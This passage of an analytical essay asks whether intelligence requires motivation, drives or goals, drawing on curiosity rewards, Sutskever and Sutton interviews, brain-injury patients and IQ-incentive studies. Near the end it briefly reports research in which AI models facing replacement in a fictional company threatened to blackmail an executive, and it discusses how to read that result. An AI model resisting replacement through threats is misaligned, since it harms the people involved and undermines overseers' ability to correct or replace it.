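| Room | Prediction error | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
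|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Static | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Lock | 6, 3, 1 | 6, 3, 1 | 3, 2 |

An agent that seeks surprise will find a television showing static and keep watching it. Static is always unpredictable, so the agent gets the full reward forever, although there is nothing to learn. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

The column on the right uses a different formula:

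reward = error before the latest experience − error after it

This rewards the agent for learning progress. The agent gets no reward for watching the clock, because it can already predict it, or for watching the static, because watching doesn't improve its predictions. It gets rewarded for working on the lock until it stops improving, then moves on. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was an early advocate of artificial curiosity, in the early 1990s.

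Learning progress also has weaknesses. The agent has to keep measuring its errors, which takes computation. Some worthwhile skills improve slowly at first, so an agent might give up on a foreign language after an hour of hearing what seems like noise. It could also make rapid progress in predicting something useless, like the order in which a neighbour's lights go off.

An agent with unlimited computation, like AIXI, wouldn't need a curiosity reward. It could calculate how much each piece of information would be worth later and explore exactly as much as that justified. Curiosity is a shortcut for systems that can't do this calculation. This supports premise 2, although the shortcut here is just a subtraction.

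### Sutskever's proposal

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and became very bad at making decisions. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agreed that emotion should be "some kind of a value function thing", though he didn't think machine learning had a great analogy for it. He suggested that evolution hard-coded how emotions influence the human value function.

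His explanation of why this would help starts from how developers usually train reasoning models. The model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces an answer, and only then does it get a score, so it learns nothing until the end. A value function can give it a signal earlier. In the standard version, the signal is

signal = r + γV(new state) − V(old state)

where r is any reward received in between. Suppose a model is trying to prove a theorem and starts down a path whose value is 0.6. After a thousand steps the path looks hopeless and the value drops to 0.1. There has been no reward, so with γ close to 1, the signal is about −0.5. The training program can use it straight away to make that path less likely next time, even if the attempt has hours to run.

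Patel doubted that this is easy. A programmer may follow a wrong idea, go back and end up with something good, so it may be hard to learn which halfway points are promising. Sutskever replied that this doubt showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and he expected value functions to become useful. He also thinks people have a very reliable value function. A teenager learning to drive notices at once how badly it is going, without a teacher to score each turn, and can drive after about ten hours. He finds it plausible that emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, but he adds that hunger guides people poorly where food is abundant.

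But Sutskever thinks models have a more fundamental problem than lacking a value function, which is that they generalise much worse than people. He told Patel that anything one can do with a value function, one can do without, "just more slowly". People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though their ancestors had no use for either. He takes this as a sign that people may simply have better machine learning, with no elaborate evolved knowledge behind it.

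Defenders of Premise 2 would predict the conceded "more slowly", since the premise is about efficiency. On a long task, it can mean too slowly to be useful, as with the search that takes 3,200 years. But slowness alone isn't enough to make their case. Sutskever's proposal connects efficiency to value functions and then suggests that emotions are the human version. If he is right about the first connection, engineers can build a value function directly. He also thinks a model might learn what emotions provide from ordinary training on text, though he isn't sure.

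### Rewarding small models for being understood

Two experiments in 2025 tested whether rewards help a language model learn from less text. Children get constant responses to what they say. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) notes that children have an enormous motivation to learn language, while a base model gains nothing from being understood.

They therefore made one model's reward depend on communication. A "speaker" model summarised a passage. A "listener" model, which didn't change during training, saw only the summary and had to answer a question about the passage. The speaker got a higher reward when the listener's answer was better. The listener did worse when the researchers scrambled the words it was given, so in principle the reward could teach the speaker some grammar.

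When Stöpler and colleagues started with a speaker that had seen only 70 million tokens, the reward didn't rise in any of the four runs, and the speaker soon produced nonsense. When they started with a fully pretrained model, the reward rose, but partly because the model copied more, and its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%. When they penalised length heavily, it dropped small words like "the". Its grammar scores didn't improve in any version. The training lasted only 240 steps, so a longer run might do better.

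Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had more success with storytelling in *Once Upon a Time*. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the BabyLM text, then had it continue the same fairy-tale opening about 331,000 times. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave each story 0 to 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was the total plus a bonus for length. A model trained on 90 million words and then on this storytelling task, which used 1 million words of input, scored higher than one trained on 500 million words of text alone. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of prediction.

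That comparison overstates the reward's benefit. The teacher model that judged the result had also given the marks during training, so only the practised model had trained for this exact test. People did not systematically rate the stories. Scores on the general BabyLM tests changed little. The model trained on the most text improved from 30.3% to 33.1% at keeping track of people and objects in a text, and its grammar stayed about the same.

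The reward saved data, but the method used more computation. Practising took 20 hours on one graphics chip because the model had to write about 20 million words of stories, while reading 900 million words took less than 10 hours.

Both experiments also suggest that reward helps much only after a lot of training in prediction. In the storytelling study, a model trained on 20 million words learned from reward to write longer stories but hardly better ones, and the benefits began somewhere between 20 and 50 million words. A child who hears 2 to 7 million words a year needs roughly three to ten years to hear 20 million, and most children successfully ask for things long before that. Either children learn more from the responses to their requests than these models do from reward, or they start with something that the models had to learn from text. Neither study shows which is true. Neither model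 had a drive; a program outside the model calculated the score.

### A selection rule or something more human?

All the savings described here depend on ranking. The potter ranks tests by how much she will learn from them, the planner ranks partial plans by how promising they are, and the curious agent ranks rooms by how much it is learning there. A system that ranked nothing would have to try things at random or in a fixed order, and would lose these savings. So premise 2 is right to the extent that a learner with limited data and computing power needs some way to select what to attend to and what to drop.

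But in these examples, whatever does the ranking doesn't have to be human-like. Short rules do it in all of them, and they work the same way whether or not the system feels anything. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games support the same conclusion, unless somebody can show that it has drives.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that people supplied the rules, and that each rule suits a particular kind of problem. Halving the range helps find a melting point but doesn't help someone learn Portuguese. Human drives and emotions help the same person in a kitchen, a courtroom and a forest, and they still work fairly well in a world that evolution never prepared them for. This is a good reply, because general intelligence needs a general way of ranking. It gives a reason to think that such a ranking is hard to build, but not that it has to consist of hunger, fear and ambition. A direct test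 would compare two learners that differ only in whether they have human-like drives and see which needs less data. Neither of the experiments with small models did this.

Premise 2 is also hard to combine with premise 3, which says that a data-processing system has no motivational architecture. If a value function or a curiosity reward counts as a motivational architecture, premise 2 becomes plausible, but some machines already have one, so the argument doesn't apply to them. If only human-like drives and emotions count, the argument applies to nearly all current machines, but premise 2 loses most of its support, because a chess engine's value function and a subtraction can provide the same kinds of saving.

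## What damage to emotion and drive does to human intellect

Some brain injuries take away part of a person's emotion or drive but leave most of their other abilities intact. These cases are the closest available comparison of human minds with and without motivation, and they bear on three claims. The first is that people need motivation to acquire intelligence, which takes a child years of learning. The second is that they need it to use intelligence, since someone who never starts thinking won't solve anything. The third and strongest is that they need it to have intelligence at all, so that a person who lost all motivation would stop being intelligent even if they could still answer hard questions.

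An adult who lost all drive and still learned new things as quickly as anyone else would be a counterexample to premise 2.

### Patient EVR

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in 1985, a patient they called EVR. Damasio later called him Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994). Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe EVR, an accountant, as prudent and responsible at home and at work until he had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. The operation damaged the underside and lower inner surface of both frontal lobes, just above the eyes. Much of this area belongs to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people judge how good or bad an option is.

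Afterwards his measured intelligence was still in the superior range, an IQ of at least 120, which about one in ten people reach. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which people with frontal lobe damage often fail. In this test, a person has to sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which of these counts. The tester says only "right" or "wrong", and changes the rule without warning after a run of correct answers.

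His life still fell apart. He put his savings into a business with a partner whom others had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs. His marriage ended, as did a second one that his relatives had advised against. Getting ready in the morning could take him two hours. To choose a restaurant, he went over each one's seating plan, menu and atmosphere, drove past to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. These changes remained stable for eight years. Because he did so well on tests, others thought he was faking his problems.

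The restaurant problem looks like a search with nothing to end it. The business partnership is a different kind of failure, because he did make a decision, but a bad one. Both failures would make sense if he could no longer rank his options properly.

EVR hadn't lost the relevant knowledge. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him written problems about social situations and moral dilemmas. He could think of several solutions, predict their consequences, and reason about right and wrong at least as well as healthy people. According to Damasio, EVR said after one of these sessions that he still wouldn't know what to do. His case is good evidence that a person can have a strong intellect and be unable to use it in his own life.

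### How the story has changed in the telling

Sutskever had read about a brain-damaged man whom he didn't name, but the details suggest Elliot. In Sutskever's account, a stroke or an accident took away the man's emotions. He still did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever told the story from memory and got the test scores and the finances right. He made small mistakes about the cause, which was a tumour and its removal, and about the long mornings, which Elliot spent shaving and washing his hair in the 1985 report. His claim that Elliot felt no emotion matters more, because Eslinger and Damasio wrote mainly about motivation and social behaviour, and Elliot's flat emotions became central only in Damasio's later work.

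Even then, the loss wasn't total. In 1990 Damasio and colleagues showed disturbing pictures to patients with this kind of damage and measured how much their skin sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. The patients hardly responded when they just looked at the pictures, but they did respond when they had to describe what they saw, and a sudden noise made them sweat normally. The claim that he couldn't decide because he lost his emotions is therefore a debatable explanation of the case, though retellings often present it as what the doctors observed.

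People who retell Elliot's case also tend to attribute another patient's story to him. *Descartes' Error* describes a man who spent nearly half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment. The same man had earlier driven to the clinic over ice, staying calm where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. Damasio included both stories because the lack of a gut reaction had hurt the man when he was choosing a date but helped him on the ice.

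### Somatic markers and the card game

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose a charming salesman once cheated someone out of a lot of money. When another charming salesman calls, the person's stomach tightens before they have thought of any objection. According to the hypothesis, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links types of situation to the bodily states that went with earlier outcomes. When a similar option comes up, this region brings back that state, either in the body or in the brain's representation of the body. The feeling marks the option as good or bad, so the person can reject bad options without analysing them. EVR could still list his options, but on this account no feeling marked them as good or bad.

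Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this in 1994 with what is now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays some money, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Decks | Winnings per card | Penalties per ten cards | Result per ten cards |
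|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Someone who takes 60 cards from A and B and 40 from C and D can expect to lose

(6 × $250) − (4 × $250) = $500.

Healthy players sampled all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage, including EVR, kept going back to A and B. In later experiments that added the skin measurements, healthy players developed a slight sweat before reaching for a bad deck, but the patients didn't. In 1997 the team stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew about it. Healthy players seemed to start making good choices before they could explain them. Some of the patients could say which decks were bad but still chose them.

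*A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) challenged the finding about healthy players. The questions in the 1997 study were very general, so players might have known more than they said. Maia and McClelland asked specific questions, such as how good each deck was on a numerical scale and what it would pay on average. Their players were more reliable at identifying the better decks than at choosing them. When they chose well, they could nearly always report enough knowledge to explain the choice, so there is little need to explain it by an unconscious bodily signal.

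In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland had tested only healthy people and hadn't measured skin responses. They also argued that the signals needn't be unconscious, because the hypothesis is about what happens between knowing something and acting on it. That seems a fair defence, since Maia and McClelland's experiment doesn't explain the more striking half of the 1997 result, in which patients named the bad decks and still picked from them.

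A simpler explanation for why patients with ventromedial damage do poorly on the Iowa gambling task is that they may have trouble changing their minds, rather than being generally blind to bad outcomes. Decks A and B pay well at first and bring heavy penalties later, so a player has to unlearn an early preference. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties appeared from the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people.

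The bodily part of the hypothesis has even weaker support. Dunn and Lawrence point out in their review that the evidence for it comes largely from this one game. People with injuries high in the spinal cord, which cut off much of the feeling from the body, played the game normally (North and O'Carroll, 2001). Some signals may still reach the brain by other nerves, or the brain may simulate the bodily state, but either explanation makes the hypothesis harder to test. The brain-damaged patients' bad decisions in daily life are well established, but nobody has shown that missing bodily feelings cause them.

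### Patients who invested better

Baba Shiv and colleagues reported a result in 2005 that seems to point the other way. They gave each participant $20 and offered 20 chances to invest a dollar. Anyone who invested handed over the dollar, and the experimenter tossed a coin. Heads returned nothing, and tails returned $2.50. The average return is therefore

(0.5 × $0) + (0.5 × $2.50) = $1.25 for each dollar.

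Investing every time is the best plan, with an average final total of $25 and only about a 13% chance of ending below the original $20.

The 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion invested in about 84% of the rounds, compared with 58% for healthy people and 61% for patients whose damage was elsewhere. Much of the difference came from what people did after losing. Healthy people who had just lost a dollar invested in the next round only 41% of the time, even though the loss had no effect on the next coin toss. The first group kept investing about as often as before.

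Those patients finished with an average of $25.70, against $22.80 for the healthy group. Part of that was luck, because someone who invests in 84% of rounds can expect about $24.20. The share of rounds in which they invested is therefore a better measure of their judgment than their winnings.

Shiv's result and the Iowa card game result are consistent if damage to these areas makes people less sensitive to losses. Ignoring losses would help in Shiv's game, where the risky option was the good one, and hurt in the Iowa game, where it was the bad one. Shiv's patients may therefore have done well without working out the odds better than anyone else.

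The healthy investors' results are a problem for the view that emotions simply make human decisions efficient. Fear of loss is a quick rule, and it led them to decide badly even in a game simple enough to work out on paper. People wouldn't necessarily be better off without such rules, because few decisions in life are bets with known odds. EVR's bankruptcy is a better guide to what happens outside the laboratory.

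### Patients who wait to be asked

Unlike EVR, who did plenty of things, most of them unwise, people with auto-activation deficit do almost nothing unless somebody prompts them. The usual cause is damage in both hemispheres to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help start and select actions. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, describe the deficit as a failure to start mental activity spontaneously, which outside stimulation can completely reverse. Many of the patients say their minds are empty when nobody is talking to them.

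*Empty mind* (Bernard Baars, 2002) retells several of Laplane and Dubois's cases. One man lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth. When someone asked what he was doing, he said he was waiting for a light. Another stood with his hands on a lawn mower for 45 minutes, but started moving as soon as his son told him to. A businessman who had brain damage after a wasp sting did almost nothing all day, but could play high-level bridge with encouragement.

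Michel Habib describes two patients more fully in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004). Athymhormia is an older name for much the same syndrome. One patient, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. The other, a 60-year-old professor, used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes, he could sit silently in front of his doctor for as long as the doctor let him. When the doctor asked what he had been thinking about, he answered that it was nothing at all. He answered questions briefly and very appropriately, and sometimes still taught, as a routine. In seven years he never started a conversation with his doctor, and he showed no sign of depression, boredom or distress.

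Yet his tests showed a high level of intellect, normal concentration and intact memory. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) also reported normal intellectual capacities in all three of its patients. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual function. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a man known as KD, whose verbal and non-verbal IQs were in the normal range after two strokes, but who had lost his job and then not bothered to claim unemployment benefit.

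These are unusually pure cases. Habib thinks loss of motivation more often comes with problems of memory or attention, and *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that the syndrome has often occurred with poor planning and control. Doctors are more likely to publish surprising cases, so the published scores don't show what usually happens. But if motivation were part of intelligence itself, there should be no such cases at all. The claim that people need motivation to have intelligence therefore looks wrong, unless the patients kept some motivation that could meet that need.

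These patients probably kept some emotion and drive. According to Baars, they react with suitable emotions to good or bad news, though the feeling soon fades. One of Laplane's patients felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine, which suggests he still had urges. An experiment also suggests that the patients' bodies still respond to rewards. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues asked 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a handgrip. When told to squeeze harder or more gently, they did so just as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease did. Their skin also responded normally to larger sums of money. But when the money depended on how hard they squeezed, they didn't squeeze harder for larger sums.

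Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois offered an explanation in 2006. They distinguished three kinds of apathy, which mainly involve problems with linking emotion to action, with planning, or with activating thought and action at all. They considered the third the most severe. In their view, the basal ganglia help a relevant signal stand out from the background activity of the frontal lobes. When the basal ganglia are damaged, a person's own impulse to make tea stays too weak to make them act, but a question from someone else is strong enough to get a response.

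The professor is fairly similar to an oracle, a system that answers when asked and otherwise does nothing. The match isn't perfect, because Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails, and many patients stop a task as soon as the encouragement stops. Unlike an oracle, the professor had also spent decades reading, teaching and getting up at three in the morning because he wanted to. His tests measured what remained after he lost that drive, so they can't show that anyone could build such a mind without it.

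### Could they still learn?

Tests found the professor's memory intact. In such tests, a person typically takes in something new, like a short story or a list of words, and recalls it later. If the professor could do that normally, he could still learn from very little data when another person chose the data and told him what to do with it. This counts against the strongest reading of premise 2, that quick learning is impossible without an active drive.

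He hadn't found even the first rule after 50 cards on the card-sorting test that EVR had passed. The police officer was moderately impaired on the same test. Nobody tells the person the rule, so they have to guess, notice the result and try something else. This is close to what the ARC-AGI-3 games require, and much closer to action efficiency than learning a list of words is. Drives might matter mainly for this kind of learning, where the learner has to decide what to try next.

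But the damage could also have caused the failure directly, rather than through lost drive. The basal ganglia form loops with several parts of the frontal lobes, including parts that people use to find and switch rules, and a small stroke can affect more than one loop. Habib quotes another team's case of a travelling salesman who lost his initiative and some of his memory and abstract reasoning after strokes in the thalamus, another part of these loops. His reasoning recovered within a year but his initiative didn't, which shows that one problem can persist without the other.

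KD provides a more direct test of reward and learning. Adam and colleagues had him watch a traffic light on a screen and move his eyes to a target when it turned green. The reward in pence was

150 × e^(−t/100)

where t is the time in milliseconds after the green light. A move 63 milliseconds after green earned about 80p, and one after 280 milliseconds about 9p. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to react, so the only way to earn a large reward was to guess when the light would change. Moving too soon cost 10p.

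Healthy people learned to take the gamble. Their early eye movements rose from 31% of the total in the first hundred trials to 45% in the third hundred. KD's share was 8% at the start and 7% at the end. He then took a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, a chemical that affects how strongly people respond to rewards. When he played again an hour later, this time his share rose from 14% to 43%. Healthy people who repeated the game without the drug hardly changed. Over the following months, a related drug also made him less apathetic and more sociable.

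Restoring KD's response to reward restored his learning, at least in this game. But he is a single patient, and he may have understood how to win but not cared enough to take the risk. The game was also about earning money, so we would expect indifference to money to affect how he played. The result supports a link between learning by trial and some working reward signal.

*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes some people with similar problems who talk readily about their plans and goals but can't get started. They seem to have wants but lack the push that normally turns wants into action, whereas the professor reported no wants at all. The word "motivation" covers both the wants and the push, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that intelligence needs motivation.

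### Effort and IQ scores

Healthy people also vary in how much they care about a test. If effort strongly affects IQ scores, the scores measure motivation as well as ability, and intellect and motivation would be harder to separate than they appear to be in the patients.

Angela Duckworth and colleagues argued in 2011 that it does. They combined experiments, covering about 2,000 people, in which some test-takers received a reward for doing well. The rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. An IQ scale has a standard deviation of 15 points, so that is

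0.64 × 15 = 9.6 points.

People with below-average scores gained about 14 points and people with above-average scores about 4. In a separate study of 251 boys, observers watched videos of them taking an IQ test and rated how hard each boy tried. The ratings predicted how the boys' lives later went, and accounting for them made IQ a weaker predictor, especially of outcomes outside school.

Critics later pointed out that the combined experiments include work by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to submitting false research reports. His study of incentives with pupils in special education found unusually large gains. The criminal case concerned his research on drug treatments, so it doesn't prove that he made up the incentive data. But those data are too suspect to rely on, and they raise the average in the group where Duckworth and colleagues found the largest effect.

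In experiments published in 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac offered money for good test scores to a randomly chosen group of their 1,201 adult participants. Across the experiments, the offer raised scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, and larger payments didn't produce larger gains. People who said they had tried harder scored somewhat better, but Bates and Gignac think this is partly because people who find a test easy may feel that they are trying harder.

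The new experiments are the better evidence for ordinary adults, and they suggest that extra motivation adds little once someone is already trying. They are much weaker evidence about people who aren't trying at all, because all the volunteers had agreed to take a test. A child who stares out of the window will score badly at any level of ability, because motivation affects whether people use their intelligence. This effect probably has a threshold: a person needs enough motivation to attend to the question, as the professor had when the examiner asked one, and more than that hardly helps.

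### Growing up without it

Patients injured as adults can't show whether people need motivation to acquire an intellect. Researchers at the University of Iowa found better evidence in two young adults who had suffered frontal damage as babies, one of them during tumour surgery at three months. Both had largely normal scores on intellectual tests, but they behaved recklessly, couldn't keep jobs and showed little or no guilt. Unlike EVR, who could still explain what a sensible person would do, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems.

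EVR had learned the rules of social life before his injury and still knew them afterwards, whereas these two seem never to have learned them properly, although they learned to talk and read. This suggests that emotional responses help with some kinds of learning more than others, particularly learning about other people. But these are only two cases, and neither person lacked drives. A child with auto-activation deficit from birth would be a closer test, but the patients that Habib and Laplane describe had all developed normally first. The youngest in one series was a woman of 19, whose parents once found her badly sunburnt on a beach because she hadn't moved to stay in the shade of her umbrella.

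In 2014 Matthias Gruber and colleagues measured how much curiosity helps healthy people remember. They asked volunteers how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions, showed them each answer once, and later tested their memory. The volunteers remembered about 71% of the answers they had been curious about and 54% of the others. Curiosity's total effect over a childhood could be much larger, since curious children also seek out more to learn. But the volunteers still remembered more than half of the answers that hardly interested them. Much of their ability to learn quickly therefore worked without much curiosity.

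## Whether intelligence needs goals of its own

The professor with auto-activation deficit never set himself a question, but he tried to answer when his doctor asked him one. So he had goals of a kind, as long as somebody supplied them. The shorter argument, that data-processing systems aren't intelligent because they have no goals, is about a system that doesn't have even supplied goals.

Whether the argument works depends on what a goal is. In the weakest sense, a system has a goal if it steers toward an outcome and corrects itself when it goes off course, as a satnav does. A system may also hold the goal as its own and care whether it succeeds. People usually care about the goals they work toward, but not always. A girl who practises the piano only because her father insists is working toward his goal. Ten years later the goal may have become her own, so that she plays every evening without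 being told to and is miserable when she breaks a finger.

### McCarthy's definition

The premise that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals goes back to John McCarthy. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) counts only the computational part of that ability as intelligence. For example, when two people are getting a piano up a narrow staircase, one might work out that it will fit if they take the legs off, while the other does most of the lifting. Both help achieve the goal, but only the first person's contribution is computational.

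There is a good reason to mention goals in a definition of intelligence. Mitchell (2023) points out in *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence* that intelligent behaviour is good or bad relative to an agent's goals. For example, if a father playing chess moves his queen to a square where his six-year-old daughter can take it, the move is a blunder if he wants to win but clever if he wants her to enjoy the game.

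McCarthy didn't require an intelligent machine to originate its own goals. He thought some machines already had a degree of intelligence. He also described planning programs, which produce a strategy from general facts, facts about the situation and a statement of a goal. The goal is part of the input, and a programmer can replace it without making the program less intelligent.

Richard Sutton expressed the same idea in terms of reward. In an interview published by AIhub, he said that the modern way to formulate a goal is as reward, so anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent almost by definition. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that knowledge, learning, perception and the other abilities involved in intelligence all serve to maximise reward.

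### Sutton's case against language models

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel asked Sutton what language models were missing. Sutton's main answer was a goal. Without one, he argued, no response is better than another. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and the learner can check whether it did. A language model learns only what a person did in some situation, with the implicit suggestion that it should do the same. For example, a local who is confused about the streets might wrongly tell a stranger to turn left for the station. A model that predicts the conversation perfectly will give the same wrong directions.

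Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Predicting the tokens that arrive doesn't influence them.

Sutton is right about training on text, because the documents already exist and the model's guess can't affect what comes next. When someone uses the model, though, everything it writes depends on the tokens it has already produced. But a system can influence what happens next without having a goal, as a river does when it changes its banks. Nothing in a base model's training rewarded it for leading a text toward one ending over another, so it seems to have no goals apart from those of the characters it imitates.

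Sutton's claim that there is no right thing to say is too strong for factual questions. The product of 17 and 23 is 391, whoever asks and whatever they want. His claim is more plausible when the question is which of many true things is worth saying, because truth alone doesn't settle that.

Patel then pointed out that models had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. He asked why developers couldn't do the same in other fields. Sutton thought mathematics was different because it consists of working out consequences, much like planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the empirical world by acting in it. But he granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that in a way someone gives it that goal.

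He may have conceded more than he intended. Finding a proof hardly changes the world either. It differs from predicting a document because the proof appears only if the model produces it, so the model can succeed or fail through what it does. The same is true of a coding agent that has to stop a game from crashing, and we can observe whether the game crashes. If a model can have the goal of finding a proof, it's hard to see why an agent can't have the goal of fixing the game.

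Sutton could reply that the agent doesn't learn from what happens to it, a point he and Patel also disagreed on. Patel said a model can predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model won't be surprised if the user says something else, and won't change as a result. Patel countered that a model often notices halfway through a problem that its approach is wrong and starts again. Coding agents also do this when a fix fails. But an agent's weights stay the same, so a week later it will have lost what it learned unless it kept notes.

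Patel sums up Sutton's position as a complaint that language models can't learn on the job. That may be a serious limitation, but it is different from lacking goals. A man with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within hours and still want to eat.

Sutton doesn't require an agent's goals to be its own, either. When Patel asked what the reward should be for a general learning agent, Sutton said it was arbitrary. For a chess player it's winning, for a squirrel it might involve getting nuts, and for animals in general it's gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He would also reward an agent for understanding its surroundings better. On Sutton's view, then, an intelligent system needs some goal, but an engineer can supply it, as with a chess program.

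### A test for having a goal

Sutton's earlier work contains a test for whether something has a goal, and this test makes his position on language models harder to maintain. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) says that a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it in terms of outcomes than mechanisms. He concludes that having a goal depends partly on who is looking. For example, a person using a thermostat sees a device that is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while a person repairing it sees a switch and some wires. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, traces the idea to Daniel Dennett and notes that Sutton had already proposed it in 2016.

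A coding agent easily passes the test of whether knowing a goal lets us predict what a system will do. If we know only that a user wants a crashing game to run, we can predict that the agent will look for an error message, change something, run the game and try something else if it still crashes. Nobody could predict that by studying the agent's billions of weights. The result is different for GPT-2. When it made up a president, its text was easier to understand as the continuation of a document than as an attempt to inform anyone.

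Under this test, a coding agent might no longer count as having goals once someone understood its mechanism well enough to predict everything it did, although nothing about the agent had changed. The same would be true of a person whose brain a scientist understood completely. Sutton could reply that even this scientist could predict a man's behaviour more quickly by knowing that he wants lunch, but that reply also works for the agent. Anyone who accepts the test will find it difficult to say that people really have goals and machines only seem to.

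### Goals that come from somebody else

Several critics argue that general intelligence requires more than a goal in the weak sense. In *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) argue that a generally intelligent system must pursue its own agenda, meaning that it must prefer some states of its surroundings to others and choose actions that tend to bring about the states it prefers. They also require it to think about things other than its immediate input and to connect its symbols with what they stand for.

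Kugele and Franklin count ordinary reinforcement learning agents as autonomous, so on their view a system can have its "own" agenda even if engineers wrote the reward. The agenda is explicit if the agent has a value function, which assigns numbers to states, and implicit if the agent has only learned which actions tend to lead to reward. Developers train reasoning models in much this way. The view is reasonable, since nobody chooses their first goals. People get hunger from evolution and many of their ambitions from their parents, and they still hold these goals themselves.

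Kugele and Franklin defend the requirement by listing what they think happens to people and animals with reduced autonomy: an inability to feel pleasure, trouble keeping attention on a task, and movement disorders such as Tourette's syndrome. They infer that a system with no autonomy cannot be generally intelligent. The inference is weak, because people with Tourette's syndrome usually have ordinary intelligence, and some of the patients with auto-activation deficit had lost nearly all their initiative without losing their intellect.

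Intelligence in carrying out a task doesn't depend on who set the task. Suppose a secretary organises a conference on drainage law, a subject that bores her. She notices that the date clashes with a religious holiday, negotiates with the hotel, and seats two feuding professors at opposite ends of the hall. Nobody would think her less intelligent because the goal is her employer's.

Ma and Narayanan hold that intelligence requires motivation, but in their thought experiment a person gives the agent its goal of earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent is a language model with tools, and it uses files as memory. It looks for work it could sell, such as fixing code, compares what each method earns, and does more of whatever pays best. The person carries out the agent's direct instructions, such as getting past a check meant to stop bots, but the agent has to come up with all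 the ideas. Ma and Narayanan see survival as just a long and difficult goal in a complicated world, and they think a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could require just as much intelligence.

The thought experiment assumes an agent that already works well, so it doesn't show that anyone could build one. But if such an agent earned the money through methods nobody had suggested to it, the fact that somebody else wanted the money would be a poor reason to call it unintelligent.

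The secretary's case shows that the goal of a task can belong to someone else, but not that a mind with no goals of its own could do the task. Her employer set the task, but she turns up because she wants her wages, and she can guess what delegates will complain about because she has been hungry and bored at conferences herself.

It isn't clear that today's models lack goals of their own. Training gives many of them a tendency to help whoever is using them, which is a standing goal in a weak sense because it persists across tasks without any user setting it. On Daily Nous, a reader called Andrew asks about reports that models have tried to blackmail their users. Another reader replies that he knows of no such experiments, and that a chatbot that writes "Free me!" has only produced text that resembles other text.

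Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which models from several developers, placed in a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace them. They often threatened to reveal his affair, though no user had told them to. But the researchers had set up the story so that blackmail was an obvious next move, and a model playing a part in a familiar kind of plot might have done the same. The result shows that models can pursue outcomes nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence that they have goals that last beyond the scenario.

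### Necessary, but perhaps not part of the definition

Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence requires independent goals. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of what intelligence is.

Will Conner objects in the Daily Nous discussion that this misses the point. He thinks it plausible that any generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Forming goals would then be necessary for general intelligence without being part of it, just as a person needs oxygen to do long division, though no definition of long division mentions oxygen. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about the definition but wrong that a system could be generally intelligent without goals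 of its own.

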